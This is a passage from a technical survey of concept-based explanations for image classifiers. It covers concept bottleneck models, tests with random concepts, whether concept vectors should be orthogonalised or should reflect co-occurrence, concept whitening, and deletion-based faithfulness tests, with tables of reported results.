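*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) keeps a trained encoder and replaces its head with a linear classifier trained on concept scores. The score for concept i is (h·cᵢ)/‖cᵢ‖², which comes from projecting the activation h onto the concept vector cᵢ. A penalty on the classifier's weights sets many of them to zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts.

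The concept vectors can be CAVs fitted to labelled examples or, if the encoder is CLIP's, text vectors. For the text version, Yuksekgonul and colleagues collected each class's parts, properties, materials and broader categories from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. A hybrid version adds a second classifier that works directly on the activations and corrects the first classifier's errors. The table gives accuracy for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and mean average precision for 20 kinds of object in COCO-Stuff.

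| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no concepts | 88.8% | 70.1% | 77.0% |
| Concepts from labelled examples | 77.7% | 52.0% | 74.1% |
| Concepts from text | 83.3% | 60.0% | 75.5% |
| Concepts from text, hybrid | 87.4% | 69.1% | 76.9% |

Concept vectors taken from text did better than those learned from labelled examples on all three datasets, but there were also more of them. CIFAR-100 had 527 text phrases and 170 labelled concepts, so the size of the set may explain part of the gain. The hybrid model recovers nearly all the lost accuracy by using information that the concepts don't cover.

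The quality of text vectors is also limited by how well CLIP has learned the subject. Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider CLIP less reliable for specialised concepts such as the blue-whitish veil, a sign of melanoma. They used labelled examples instead for their skin-lesion classifiers.

### Letting a language model propose the concepts

The label-free bottleneck extends the idea to encoders that have no text encoder of their own. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, build it in four steps:

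1. Ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and its broader categories. Remove phrases that are too long, too close to a class name or nearly the same as another phrase, and those that score low with CLIP on all the training images.
2. Compute CLIP's score for every remaining phrase on every training image.
3. Train a linear layer on the original encoder's activations so that each output follows CLIP's scores for one phrase across the images. Drop any phrase that the layer cannot reproduce well.
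4. Fit a sparse linear classifier to the outputs, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

The third step standardises both sets of scores, cubes them and maximises their cosine similarity. Cubing turns standardised scores of 1 and 3 into 1 and 27, so the images that show a concept most clearly dominate the fit. The rows of the linear layer are the concept vectors. They lie in the original encoder's activation space, and CLIP only supplies the targets.

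The model reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet with 4,505 concepts, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On CUB it reached 74.3%, compared with 76.7%, without using any of the dataset's concept labels. Some of the loss comes from sparsity, since an equally sparse classifier fitted directly to the activations reached 74.4% on ImageNet and 76.0% on CUB.

### Writing an image as a sum of words

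Both bottlenecks score each phrase separately, so "dog", "puppy" and "pet" can all score highly for the same picture. Bhalla and colleagues instead look for a short list of words whose vectors add up to the image's vector. Their method, SpLiCE, uses a fixed dictionary of the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of web captions, after removing near-duplicates. With the text vectors as the columns of C and the image vector as z, it solves

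minimise ‖w‖₀ subject to w ≥ 0 and cos(z, Cw) ≥ 1 − ε

where ‖w‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights and ε is the permitted error. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so in practice the method penalises the sum of the weights instead of their number. Bhalla and colleagues recommend settings that leave about 10 to 30 words per image.

SpLiCE excludes negative weights because few concepts have a meaningful opposite. "Night" might stand for minus "day", but "tiger" has no obvious counterpart. This restriction makes the modality gap a serious obstacle, since combining text vectors with only positive weights cannot reach a region that contains only images. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image vector from each image vector and the average text vector from each word vector, then rescales the results to length 1.

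The method also assumes that CLIP adds concepts together. To test this, the researchers placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and approximated the combined image's vector as a weighted sum of the two pictures' vectors. The best weights were close to one half each, as they had predicted. But the cosine between the weighted sum and the combined image's actual vector was only about 0.76, an angle of roughly 40 degrees, so addition describes CLIP's image vectors only loosely.

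Similarly, SpLiCE's reconstructions nearly match CLIP's accuracy when classifying images by the closest class name, but have low cosine similarity to the original vectors. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the words capture only the vectors' meaning. The low similarity could also mean that CLIP encodes visual properties that the dictionary has no words for.

### Searching down a hierarchy

Sparse coding treats the dictionary as a flat list, so it can describe a cat with "animal" and "vehicle" together. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, prevent this by arranging the concepts in a tree. Each entry in their dictionary is the difference between a category's vector and its parent's. A cat is then the sum

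cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

and each difference stands for whatever sets the narrower category apart. For "polar bear" minus "bear", the closest text vectors described thick white fur.

The standard algorithm for sparse coding, orthogonal matching pursuit, repeatedly picks the entry that best matches the part of the image vector not yet explained. The hierarchical version considers only the children of the category it picked last. Because a wrong pick near the top would confine all later picks to the wrong branch, it keeps several candidate paths (up to 32 on ImageNet) and returns the one with the smallest remaining error.

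Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, on a ten-class subset called ImageNette, and on CIFAR-100. The class hierarchies for the first two come from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, and a language model generated the one for CIFAR-100. On all three datasets, the method recovered the correct path through the hierarchy with higher precision and recall than ordinary matching pursuit, a concept bottleneck model and a nearest-neighbour search down the tree, and its classification accuracy was similar to theirs. With only a few ImageNet pictures per class, it had the highest accuracy of the interpretable methods.

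The gain in precision and recall is partly due to the method only being able to return paths that exist in the tree. Each path also ends at a class, so finding the whole path amounts to classifying the image. The concept names come from a hierarchy of words, but the vectors come from images. Each class vector is the average of CLIP's vectors for pictures of that class, and each broader category's vector is the average of its children's vectors. This avoids the modality gap but again requires labelled images, though they only need class labels.

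### Phrases that pictures do not show

A language model draws its concepts for a class from its training text, so images of the class may not show them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lists for skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". Oikarinen and colleagues' filters remove some phrases like these, but a phrase can pass if its CLIP scores correlate with some other property of the images.

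In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) measured how often the resulting concepts are wrong. They used synthetic pictures, divided into 36 classes, that each showed a single object with a known shape, colour and texture. They trained bottlenecks on four sets of concept labels. Three sets came from CLIP, the image model DINOv3, and Grounding DINO, a detector that searches a picture for a given phrase. The fourth was the true labels with 25% random errors. They then classified the images from the predicted concepts, once with a trained classifier and once with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes.

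| Source of labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was nearly perfect even when almost half the concept labels were wrong, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts match their names. Random labelling errors did little harm because they largely cancel out in training, but systematic ones, such as labelling every stretch of water "boat", change what the concept vector detects. These pictures show geometric shapes on white backgrounds and are very different from the photographs the labelling models learned from, so errors may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

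### Random vectors and random words

A classifier that can compensate for wrong concepts may also work without real ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random vectors and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors, and bottlenecks with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random vectors.

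The reason is that both stages are linear. If vᵢ is a concept vector and wᵢ its weight for a class, the class score is

Σ wᵢ(vᵢ·h) = (Σ wᵢvᵢ)·h

The classifier can therefore produce any weight vector that is a linear combination of the concept vectors. In a layer with d numbers, d random vectors almost always span the whole space, so the bottleneck can copy any linear head exactly. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that fewer are enough if the activations lie in a subspace. For example, if each activation has 2,048 numbers but the activations lie in a 100-dimensional subspace, 100 random vectors would be enough. The label-free model uses 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, more than twice the 2,048 numbers in its encoder's output, so its concept set is large enough to allow such copying.

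De Santis and colleagues ran the same kind of test with words. They replaced every concept for CUB with a random phrase such as "bird pizza" and changed nothing else. One method, VLG-CBM, matched the original network's accuracy while using only one or two of these phrases per decision. VLG-CBM looks for each phrase only in pictures of the classes that phrase is assigned to, so "bird pizza" becomes another name for a species. When the researchers searched for every phrase in every picture, accuracy dropped substantially, and real concepts did slightly better than random ones when each decision could use only a few.

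### Limiting the concepts in each decision

The usual response to these results is to limit how many concepts a decision may use, because copying the original head takes many vectors at once. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues, who developed VLG-CBM, proposed comparing models at the same average number of non-zero weights per class. De Santis and colleagues object that this also limits the vocabulary available to each class. A class such as "pineapple" may need different concepts for peeled fruit and for plants in a field, even if each picture needs only a few.

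Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), multiplies each concept's score by its weight, ignores the signs, and counts how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the products are 4, 3, 2.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the top three add up to 9.5 out of 10, so the count is 3. The NCC is the average count over all images and classes.

### Naming what the network has already learned

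A tight limit on the number of concepts leaves little room for useless ones, so there is more reason to start from concepts the network already has. M-CBM (De Santis et al.) trains a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and discards units that rarely activate. For each remaining unit, it shows GPT-4.1 ten images that activate the unit, with the relevant region highlighted, and ten that don't, and prompts it to suggest a name.

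The name is only a guess about what the unit detects, so M-CBM learns the named concept from labelled images instead of using the unit itself. GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and M-CBM uses these labels to train a new concept layer on top of the frozen encoder. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the class. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, and M-CBM used 278, 73 and 2,648 concepts for the three datasets.

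The table shows accuracy at an NCC of 5. ISIC2018 is a set of skin-lesion images in seven classes. DN-CBM, an earlier method, also uses a sparse autoencoder, but applies it to CLIP and names each unit after the nearest text vector.

| Model | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every phrase in every picture | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
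| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM, larger CLIP encoder | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

M-CBM's lead over the label-free bottleneck on CUB is about 16 points under a tight limit, but only 3 when averaged over six limits from 5 to 30. The random-word test explains part of this. M-CBM was more accurate with real concepts than with random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similar from about 10 upwards. De Santis and colleagues accept that a limit reduces leakage without eliminating it, since random words still do far better than chance.

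Label quality also remains a weak point. GPT-4.1's answers matched the human concept labels for CUB 69% of the time, or 74% when the model saw one picture at a time instead of a grid of 25. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels. Replacing GPT-4.1 with an open model gave vaguer names and fewer distinct concepts, and lowered ImageNet accuracy at an NCC of 5 from 72% to 57%.

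*AnyBottle* (2026) goes further by limiting the size of the vocabulary as well as the number of concepts used in each decision. It starts from a pool of unlabelled concepts, such as a sparse autoencoder's, and repeatedly adds the one that best explains the cases where the bottleneck's predictions still differ from those of an unrestricted classifier. The bottleneck is trained to work with any number of these concepts, taken in the order they were added, so it can use fewer for easy images and more for hard ones. On six image and two text datasets, it needed fewer concepts than earlier methods that also don't use concept labels, and its accuracy stayed close to the unrestricted classifier's.

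## Whether concept vectors should reflect or remove co-occurrence

In photographs of celebrities, neckties and moustaches tend to appear together, and researchers disagree about whether their concept vectors should reflect this. Raman and colleagues want related concepts to have similar vectors, because people reason with such relationships and an explanation without them leaves out part of the data's structure. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, want each vector to represent only its own concept, so that adding a necktie to a picture doesn't also add a moustache.

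### Building vectors from the labels alone

The most direct way to make vectors reflect co-occurrence is to leave the network out. In the label basis, a concept's vector has one entry per training image, which is 1 if the image has the concept's label and 0 if not. Five photographs of birds might give these vectors:

- white wing: (1, 1, 1, 0, 0)
- white tail: (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- black tail: (0, 0, 1, 1, 1)

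The dot product of two vectors counts the images that show both concepts. For "white wing" and "white tail" it is 2. Dividing this by 3, the number of ones in "white wing", gives 2/3, because two of the three white-winged birds have a white tail. Raman and colleagues prove that this ratio approaches the true rate of co-occurrence as the number of images grows. The rate depends on which concept's count is the divisor. Dividing by 2, the number of ones in "white tail", gives 1, because every white-tailed bird in the example has white wings.

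A concept's closest relatives are taken to be the concepts whose vectors are nearest to its own by Euclidean distance, which is the same in both directions. This distance is the square root of the number of images on which two concepts' labels differ. It is 1 between "white wing" and "white tail", 2 between "white wing" and "black tail", and about 2.2 between the two tails.

This distance can mislead for rare concepts. If one concept appears only in the fourth image and another only in the fifth, they never occur together, yet their distance is 1.4. That is shorter than the distance between "white wing" and "black tail", which share an image. Cosine similarity avoids the problem, giving 0 for the rare pair and 0.33 for the other. On their data, Raman and colleagues found that the two measures led to fairly similar results.

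Concept2Vec learns shorter vectors from the same labels. It adapts word2vec, which learns a vector for each word based on the words that appear near it. A small network learns to predict whether two concepts come from the same image, which makes the vectors of co-occurring concepts nearly parallel. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs can produce different relationships between concepts.

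### Four measures of a concept basis

Raman and colleagues compare two bases by checking whether each concept has the same nearest neighbours in both. If N(i) is the set of the t concepts nearest to concept i in basis B, and N′(i) is the same for basis B′, the distance between the bases is

δ(B, B′) = 1 − (1/k) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / t

In the bird example with t = 1, "white wing" and "white tail" are each other's nearest neighbours, and the nearest neighbour of "black tail" is "white wing". A second basis that gives both tails the same nearest neighbours, but makes "black tail" the nearest neighbour of "white wing", is at a distance of 1/3 from the first. The two bases can have vectors of different lengths, because the distance depends only on the neighbours.

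Four measures use this distance:

- Stability is 1 minus the average distance between bases that the same method produces with different random seeds.
- Robustness is 1 minus the distance between the original basis and one built after a small disturbance, which flips 1% of the concept labels and adds noise to the images.
- Responsiveness is the distance between the original basis and one built from random labels and random pixels. A low value means that the basis hardly depends on the data.
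- Relational faithfulness is 1 minus the distance between the basis and a set of importance vectors. A concept's importance vector has one entry per class, which is the class's predicted probability summed over the images with the concept, minus the same sum over the images without it.

Raman and colleagues computed the measures for the label basis, Concept2Vec, CAVs (labelled TCAV) and the averaged vectors of a concept embedding model (CEM). Their four datasets were CUB, coloured MNIST (handwritten digits in which each digit always has its own colour), dSprites (simple shapes that vary in size, position and angle) and CheXpert (chest X-rays with 13 concepts). They set t to 1 for coloured MNIST and to 3 for the others.

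| Dataset and measure | Label basis | Concept2Vec | TCAV | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, relational faithfulness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Coloured MNIST, robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Coloured MNIST, stability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| dSprites, relational faithfulness | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, robustness | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| dSprites, stability | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
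| CUB, relational faithfulness | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| CUB, robustness | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CUB, stability | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| CheXpert, relational faithfulness | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| CheXpert, robustness | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| CheXpert, stability | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

Random neighbours overlap by t/(k − 1) on average, which is 0.03 for CUB's 112 concepts but 0.25 for CheXpert's 13. The CAVs' stability of 0.26 on CheXpert is therefore no better than chance, and the label basis has only a small lead in relational faithfulness there. Responsiveness doesn't distinguish the methods either, since it ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 on CUB and from 0.73 to 0.79 on CheXpert, about what random neighbours would give.

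On dSprites, the label basis has a robustness of 0.19. Its responsiveness of 0.78 means it overlaps by 0.22 with a basis built from random labels, so flipping 1% of the labels changed its neighbours as much as replacing all of them. Raman and colleagues point out that the concepts in dSprites are only weakly correlated. When the similarities are nearly equal, a few changed labels can reorder them.

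### What the label basis is a standard for

Raman and colleagues treat the label basis as the ground truth and conclude from the gap on CUB that existing methods fail to capture known relationships. Some of that gap comes from the comparison itself. The label basis has no random seed, so its stability is 1 whatever the data. It also describes the annotations rather than the network, so two networks trained on the same images have the same label basis even if only one of them uses wing colour.

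The definition of relational faithfulness also favours the label basis. The importance of concept j for class l is twice the predicted probability of l summed over the images with the concept, minus the same probability summed over all images. The second sum is the same for every concept, so it does not affect the distance between two importance vectors. If the predictions were always correct and certain, the first sum would be the number of images of species l that have the concept, and the importance vectors would be equivalent to the label basis with the images grouped by species. A high score therefore partly reflects accurate predictions.

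The predictions come from a VGG16 network that Raman and colleagues trained as a common reference for all four bases. The CEM's score of 0.06 therefore compares its vectors with another model's predictions. The negative examples for the CAVs came from three randomly chosen concepts, which may explain some of the instability.

The low scores of the CAVs and the CEM on CUB are still a problem, because a reader who used their similarities to learn which bird features go together would get different answers from each run. The results support using label-based vectors to describe the data, but they don't show that a network's own vectors should match them.

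### Fitting CAVs at right angles

The case for isolated vectors is based on the observation that two concepts can be distinct even if they are statistically dependent. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) gives the example of hair length and gender, and proposes defining concepts so that their effects are at right angles to each other, whether or not the concepts occur together.

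Co-occurrence can hide such right angles. Suppose a necktie changes a layer's activations by (1, 0) and a moustache changes them by (0, 1). Among 100 faces, 40 have both, 10 have only a necktie, 10 have only a moustache and 40 have neither. Since 80% of the people with neckties have a moustache, compared with 20% of the others, the difference of means is (1, 0.6) for "necktie" and, by the same calculation, (0.6, 1) for "moustache". The cosine between these two vectors is 0.88, although the effects are at right angles.

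Erogullari and colleagues found this pattern in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes. Concepts that often appear together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", had similar vectors, and concepts that rarely do, such as "moustache" and "makeup", had vectors that pointed in roughly opposite directions.

This seems to contradict Raman and colleagues, who found that CAVs do not reflect co-occurrence, but the two studies fitted different vectors. Erogullari and colleagues used PatternCAVs, which are differences of means, while Raman and colleagues used the weights of linear classifiers. Raman and colleagues' test, which required matching the three nearest of 111 other concepts, was also stricter than showing that large blocks of concepts have similar vectors.

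To separate the vectors, Erogullari and colleagues fit all of them together and add a penalty:

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV is the ordinary loss for fitting the vectors. The rows of C are the vectors scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ contains their cosines, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero only when every pair is at right angles. For the two vectors in the example, the penalty is 2 × 0.88², or about 1.6. Turning each vector outwards by 31 degrees brings it to zero and gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which match the true effects exactly because the example is symmetric. A further weight β can strengthen the penalty for chosen pairs.

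The weight α sets the balance between making the vectors orthogonal and preserving what Erogullari and colleagues call directional correctness. They measure directional correctness by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a random image with the concept has a larger projection on the vector than a random image without it. If α is very large, the penalty dominates and the vectors can end up at right angles without representing their concepts.

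In tests on CelebA with VGG16, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 made the concept vectors nearly orthogonal and gave a slightly higher average AUROC than no penalty. Larger values reduced the AUROC sharply. The change in AUROC also varied by concept. In one run, "pale skin" gained the most, "young" lost the most, and "black hair" hardly changed.

The second dataset, FunnyBirds, contains generated images of birds built from interchangeable parts. Erogullari and colleagues planted a correlation by giving 70% of the birds with a particular beak the same type of tail and dividing the other 30% equally between two other types. The vectors again became nearly perpendicular with little loss of AUROC. Because the images were generated, a more direct test was also possible: swapping only the beak and comparing the change in activations with the beak's vector. The evaluation relied on angles and AUROC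 instead.

### Adding and removing concepts

Editing tests show more directly whether a vector is isolated. Erogullari and colleagues used a diffusion autoencoder, which turns a picture of a face into activations and can generate a new picture from changed activations. Moving the activations along the ordinary "necktie" vector added a necktie, but also a moustache and glasses. The orthogonalised vector added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face. They showed this in example pictures but did not count how often it happened.

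In the removal test, 40% of the blonde training images and 0.5% of the others had a printed timestamp, so that a VGG16 classifier would learn to use the timestamp as a shortcut. Half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without also had a white box. The timestamp vector's component was then subtracted from the activations, and the classifier was tested on a clean set of images and a set with a timestamp on every image.

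Subtracting the ordinary timestamp vector raised accuracy slightly on the timestamped images but reduced it considerably on the clean ones. Subtracting the orthogonalised vector gave good accuracy on both. This is probably because the ordinary vector also contained part of the direction for blonde hair, which the classifier needed. The orthogonalised vector had to be perpendicular to the vectors for the 40 original attributes, including blonde hair.

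This is good evidence that orthogonalising can prevent side effects, but the case is a favourable one because a printed timestamp has no natural connection with hair colour. A moustache and a beard, however, share hair, texture and position, so it may be appropriate for a network to represent them with overlapping directions.

### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, build the separation into the network. They object that an ordinary network has no reason to arrange its activations so that concepts have separate directions, and so replace one of its normalisation layers with a module that works in two steps:

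1. The module subtracts the mean μ from the activations and multiplies the result by a matrix W, chosen so that WᵀW is the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. The new activations have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations between axes. This is called whitening.
2. An orthogonal matrix Q rotates the whitened activations, which leaves them uncorrelated. Training chooses Q so that example images of concept j have the highest possible average on axis j.

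Training alternates between the two goals. Most steps improve the classifier while Q stays fixed, and after every 20 batches one step updates Q from the concept images. The method can start from an existing network and then needs about one more pass through the training data. On Places365, a large dataset of scene images, the accuracy of four networks changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues measured separation by dividing the average cosine between images of different concepts by the average cosine between images of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 with concept whitening. Without whitening, adding a loss for classifying the concepts reduced it only to 0.85. A network can therefore learn to recognise concepts without giving them perpendicular directions.

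Uncorrelated axes cannot fully match correlated concepts, though. If "airplane" and "sky" have a correlation of 0.6, each axis in the best uncorrelated pair has a correlation of 0.95 with its own concept and 0.32 with the other. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) makes the related criticism that an axis fitted to pictures of airplanes also captures sky. This fits one of Chen and colleagues' own examples, in which a picture of a sunset moved up the "airplane" axis in later layers. They suggest that the network may use skies to detect airplanes.

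Chen and colleagues accept that complete decorrelation may be too strict for such pairs. They propose grouping related concepts, allowing correlations within a group and keeping the groups at right angles to each other. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) also compromises, adding a constraint that preserves the relationship between parent and child concepts. Other papers keep the original two steps. Examples are *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2024) and *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025), which studies crystals.

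Whitening can also be applied before fitting vectors to a trained network. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual penalty on a classifier's weights favours directions in which the activations vary a lot. If a misleading cue such as the background causes much of the variation, the classifier tends to rely on it. Whitening removes this bias without labels for the cue, and it improved accuracy when the cue no longer matched the label.

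But whitening can also hide real relationships. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) examines vectors for mathematical concepts, fitted to the whitened activations of two language models. The vectors of a concept and its parent concept were nearly perpendicular. If the vectors have equal lengths, the reported figures imply a cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.02 for unrelated concepts. Someone who looked only at these angles could conclude that a concept and its parent are unrelated in the models.

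### Why right angles do not guarantee isolation

Zhou and Gerych distinguish two reasons why concept vectors can overlap. The concepts may occur together in the data, as in the example of the 100 faces, or the network may represent them with overlapping directions even when they vary independently.

Making the vectors perpendicular causes errors in the second case. Suppose a necktie changes the activations by (1, 0) and a moustache by (0.6, 0.8), and the two are uncorrelated in the images. The differences of means then match these effects, and their cosine is 0.6. The closest perpendicular pair is (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). A step along the new "necktie" vector equals 1.19 times the effect of a necktie minus 0.40 times the effect of a moustache. For an image of a man with a moustache, this step would add the tie and partly remove the moustache.

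In this example, adding a necktie and detecting one require different vectors. The vector (1, 0) adds only a necktie, but detecting a necktie without responding to a moustache requires (0.8, −0.6), because that vector is perpendicular to the moustache's effect. The same vector can be used for both only if the two concepts' effects are perpendicular.

Zhou and Gerych treat the two causes separately. To remove the influence of co-occurrence, they use ridge regression to predict the activations from all the concept labels at once. The coefficients for "necktie" then estimate how the activations differ between images with and without a necktie when all their other labels match. Apart from a small bias from the ridge penalty, the regression gives the true effects in both examples, including the real overlap in the second. To reduce the real overlap, they train small networks called adapters, which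 transform the output of a frozen image and text model. The transformed activations are a new representation, so concept vectors computed from them don't explain the original one.

They tested the vectors on photographs of objects, using 256 concepts. For each of 278 photographs from classes not used in training, they added up the scores for ten of its attributes and checked whether the photograph ranked among the top five. Overlap in the table is the root mean square of the cosines between vectors.

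| Adapter training | Concept vectors | Overlap | Photograph in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images to captions | Differences of means | 0.171 | 57.2% |
| Matching images to captions | Joint regression | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| Matching images to captions | Joint regression, then made perpendicular | 0 | 65.7% |
| Also separating the vectors (ConceptBasis) | Joint regression | 0.057 | 72.8% |
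| Also practising this task | Joint regression | 0.104 | 82.2% |

Making the vectors exactly perpendicular after training gave only about half the improvement of separating them during training. The most accurate version had nearly twice the overlap of ConceptBasis, so the angles between vectors are an imperfect guide to how well they combine. Zhou and Gerych also trained an adapter to separate the differences of means. When they then fitted vectors to it by joint regression, the result was 51.8%, worse than with no separation. Forcing vectors apart can do harm if they already mix several concepts.

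*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives a stronger theoretical argument for right angles in the network itself. It considers a model that has seen many cats on people but no person on a cat, and must still recognise both in a picture of a person on a cat. The paper requires linear classifiers trained on any sufficiently varied subset of the possible combinations to work on all of them, and to give the same probabilities whichever subset they were trained on. For concepts with two values and standard training, it proves that each activation must then be a sum of one part per concept, and that the changes in activation caused by different concepts must be perpendicular.

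Uselis and colleagues found this structure only partially in CLIP and similar models, and it was stronger in models that handled new combinations better. Real models can only approach the ideal of equal probabilities from every training set. According to *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), Elhage and colleagues also found that correlated properties tend to occupy perpendicular dimensions in small artificial networks. These results give a reason to look for perpendicular effects, but rotating the concept vectors of a network that lacks them won't create such effects.

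### What a preserved classification score shows

Erogullari and colleagues use AUROC to check that their vectors still represent the right concepts. A high AUROC shows that a vector can detect a concept, but very different directions can detect it equally well. If the second activation of a layer is the same for every image, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) rank the images identically and have the same AUROC, although they are 79 degrees apart. A step along (1, 5) would mostly change the second activation, which is normally constant, so its effect on the output would be unpredictable.

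Real layers have many directions with little variation, which may help explain why 40 vectors can be made perpendicular with almost no loss in AUROC. AUROC also can't distinguish a vector that detects only neckties from one that partly detects moustaches, because the two are correlated in the test images just as they are in the training images. A fall in AUROC may even be a sign of success, if the vector no longer depends on other concepts. Zhou and Gerych found such a drop, from an average AUROC of 0.907 for differences of means to 0.868 for ConceptBasis.

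A better test of whether the network represents a concept along a given direction is to alter only that concept in the image and measure how the activations change, as Pahde and colleagues did. The successful timestamp removal therefore supports the orthogonalised vectors more strongly than their AUROC does.

### Choosing a basis for its use

Whether concept vectors should reflect co-occurrence depends largely on their purpose. Guessing the colour of a bird's tail from its white wing requires co-occurrence. A perpendicular basis can't help because it gives every pair of concepts a similarity of zero. Raman and colleagues use their basis this way, to fill in missing concepts after an expert has corrected others. To add a necktie or remove a timestamp, however, one needs an isolated direction in activation space, which the label basis cannot provide because its entries stand for images.

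These goals conflict on Coloured MNIST, where the label basis gets perfect scores because each digit has the same vector as its colour. The same basis would fail completely for editing, since changing the digit would also change the colour. Isolating a concept requires at least some images that break the correlation, and here no image shows a digit in another digit's colour, so no other method could separate the two from these labels either.

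Auditing a network for shortcuts also requires vectors that isolate each concept, and making them perpendicular may not be enough. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tested a skin-lesion classifier trained on images without a certain microscope artefact. When the artefact was correlated with melanoma in the audit images, CAVs still assigned it substantial importance. Rane and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the orthogonality penalty, argue that the penalty addresses only one of the problems caused by analysing concepts one at a time.

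Their method instead divides the variation in a layer jointly among all the concepts and the class label. It attributed less than 1% of the variation to the artefact in the last two layers. The method assigns variation shared by several concepts to the one most strongly linked to the activations. Rane and colleagues present this as a convention, because the data alone cannot determine which concept the shared variation belongs to.

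An explanation can also use isolated vectors for editing and a separate table of co-occurrence rates for guessing missing concepts, so one basis doesn't have to serve both purposes.

The two sides still conflict when the aim is to find out how the network represents related concepts. If a classifier has learned a single direction for "necktie" and "moustache", a user should be able to discover this. Orthogonalising the vectors would hide it, and the label basis would show a similarity even if the network represented the two separately. The angles between concept vectors are informative only if the method doesn't force them and the dataset includes enough images of each concept without the other.

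## Whether concept explanations match what the network computes

An explanation can be wrong even if its vectors isolate their concepts perfectly. Most explanations also give each concept an importance, and the vectors and importances together should account for the network's output. Deletion tests check this by removing the most important concepts and measuring how the output changes. Surrogate tests leave the activations unchanged and use a formula, the surrogate, to predict the output from the explanation. Relational faithfulness is a different property that depends only on which concepts are similar to each other.

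### Removing concepts and watching the output

Suppose three concepts contribute 5, 3 and 2 to a class score of 10. A deletion test removes them one at a time, in the explanation's order of importance, and runs the head after each removal. If the order is right, the score falls from 10 to 5, then 2, then 0. In the reverse order, it falls to 8, then 5, then 0. The average height of the score curve is 4 in the first case and 6 in the second, so a lower curve indicates a better order.

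Bhusal and colleagues apply the test to a network's accuracy and measure the area above the curve, so a larger area is better. They pair it with an insertion test, which starts from a blank activation and adds the concepts back, most important first. Fel and colleagues adapted both tests from research on heatmaps, along with μFidelity, which removes random groups of concepts and correlates the changes in the output with the groups' total importance. They showed that four common importance measures get the best possible scores on all three tests at the last layer before the output. The network computes its output from that layer as a weighted sum, so each concept contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others.

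A deletion curve depends only on the order of the concepts. If the true importances were 5, 3 and 2, reporting them as 100, 2 and 1 would give the same curve but badly mislead a reader about how much each concept matters. Removing any concepts may also damage the prediction, so *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the top concepts with removing the same number of random ones that also favour the prediction. It makes the same comparison for keeping only the top concepts, to test whether they are enough to preserve the prediction.

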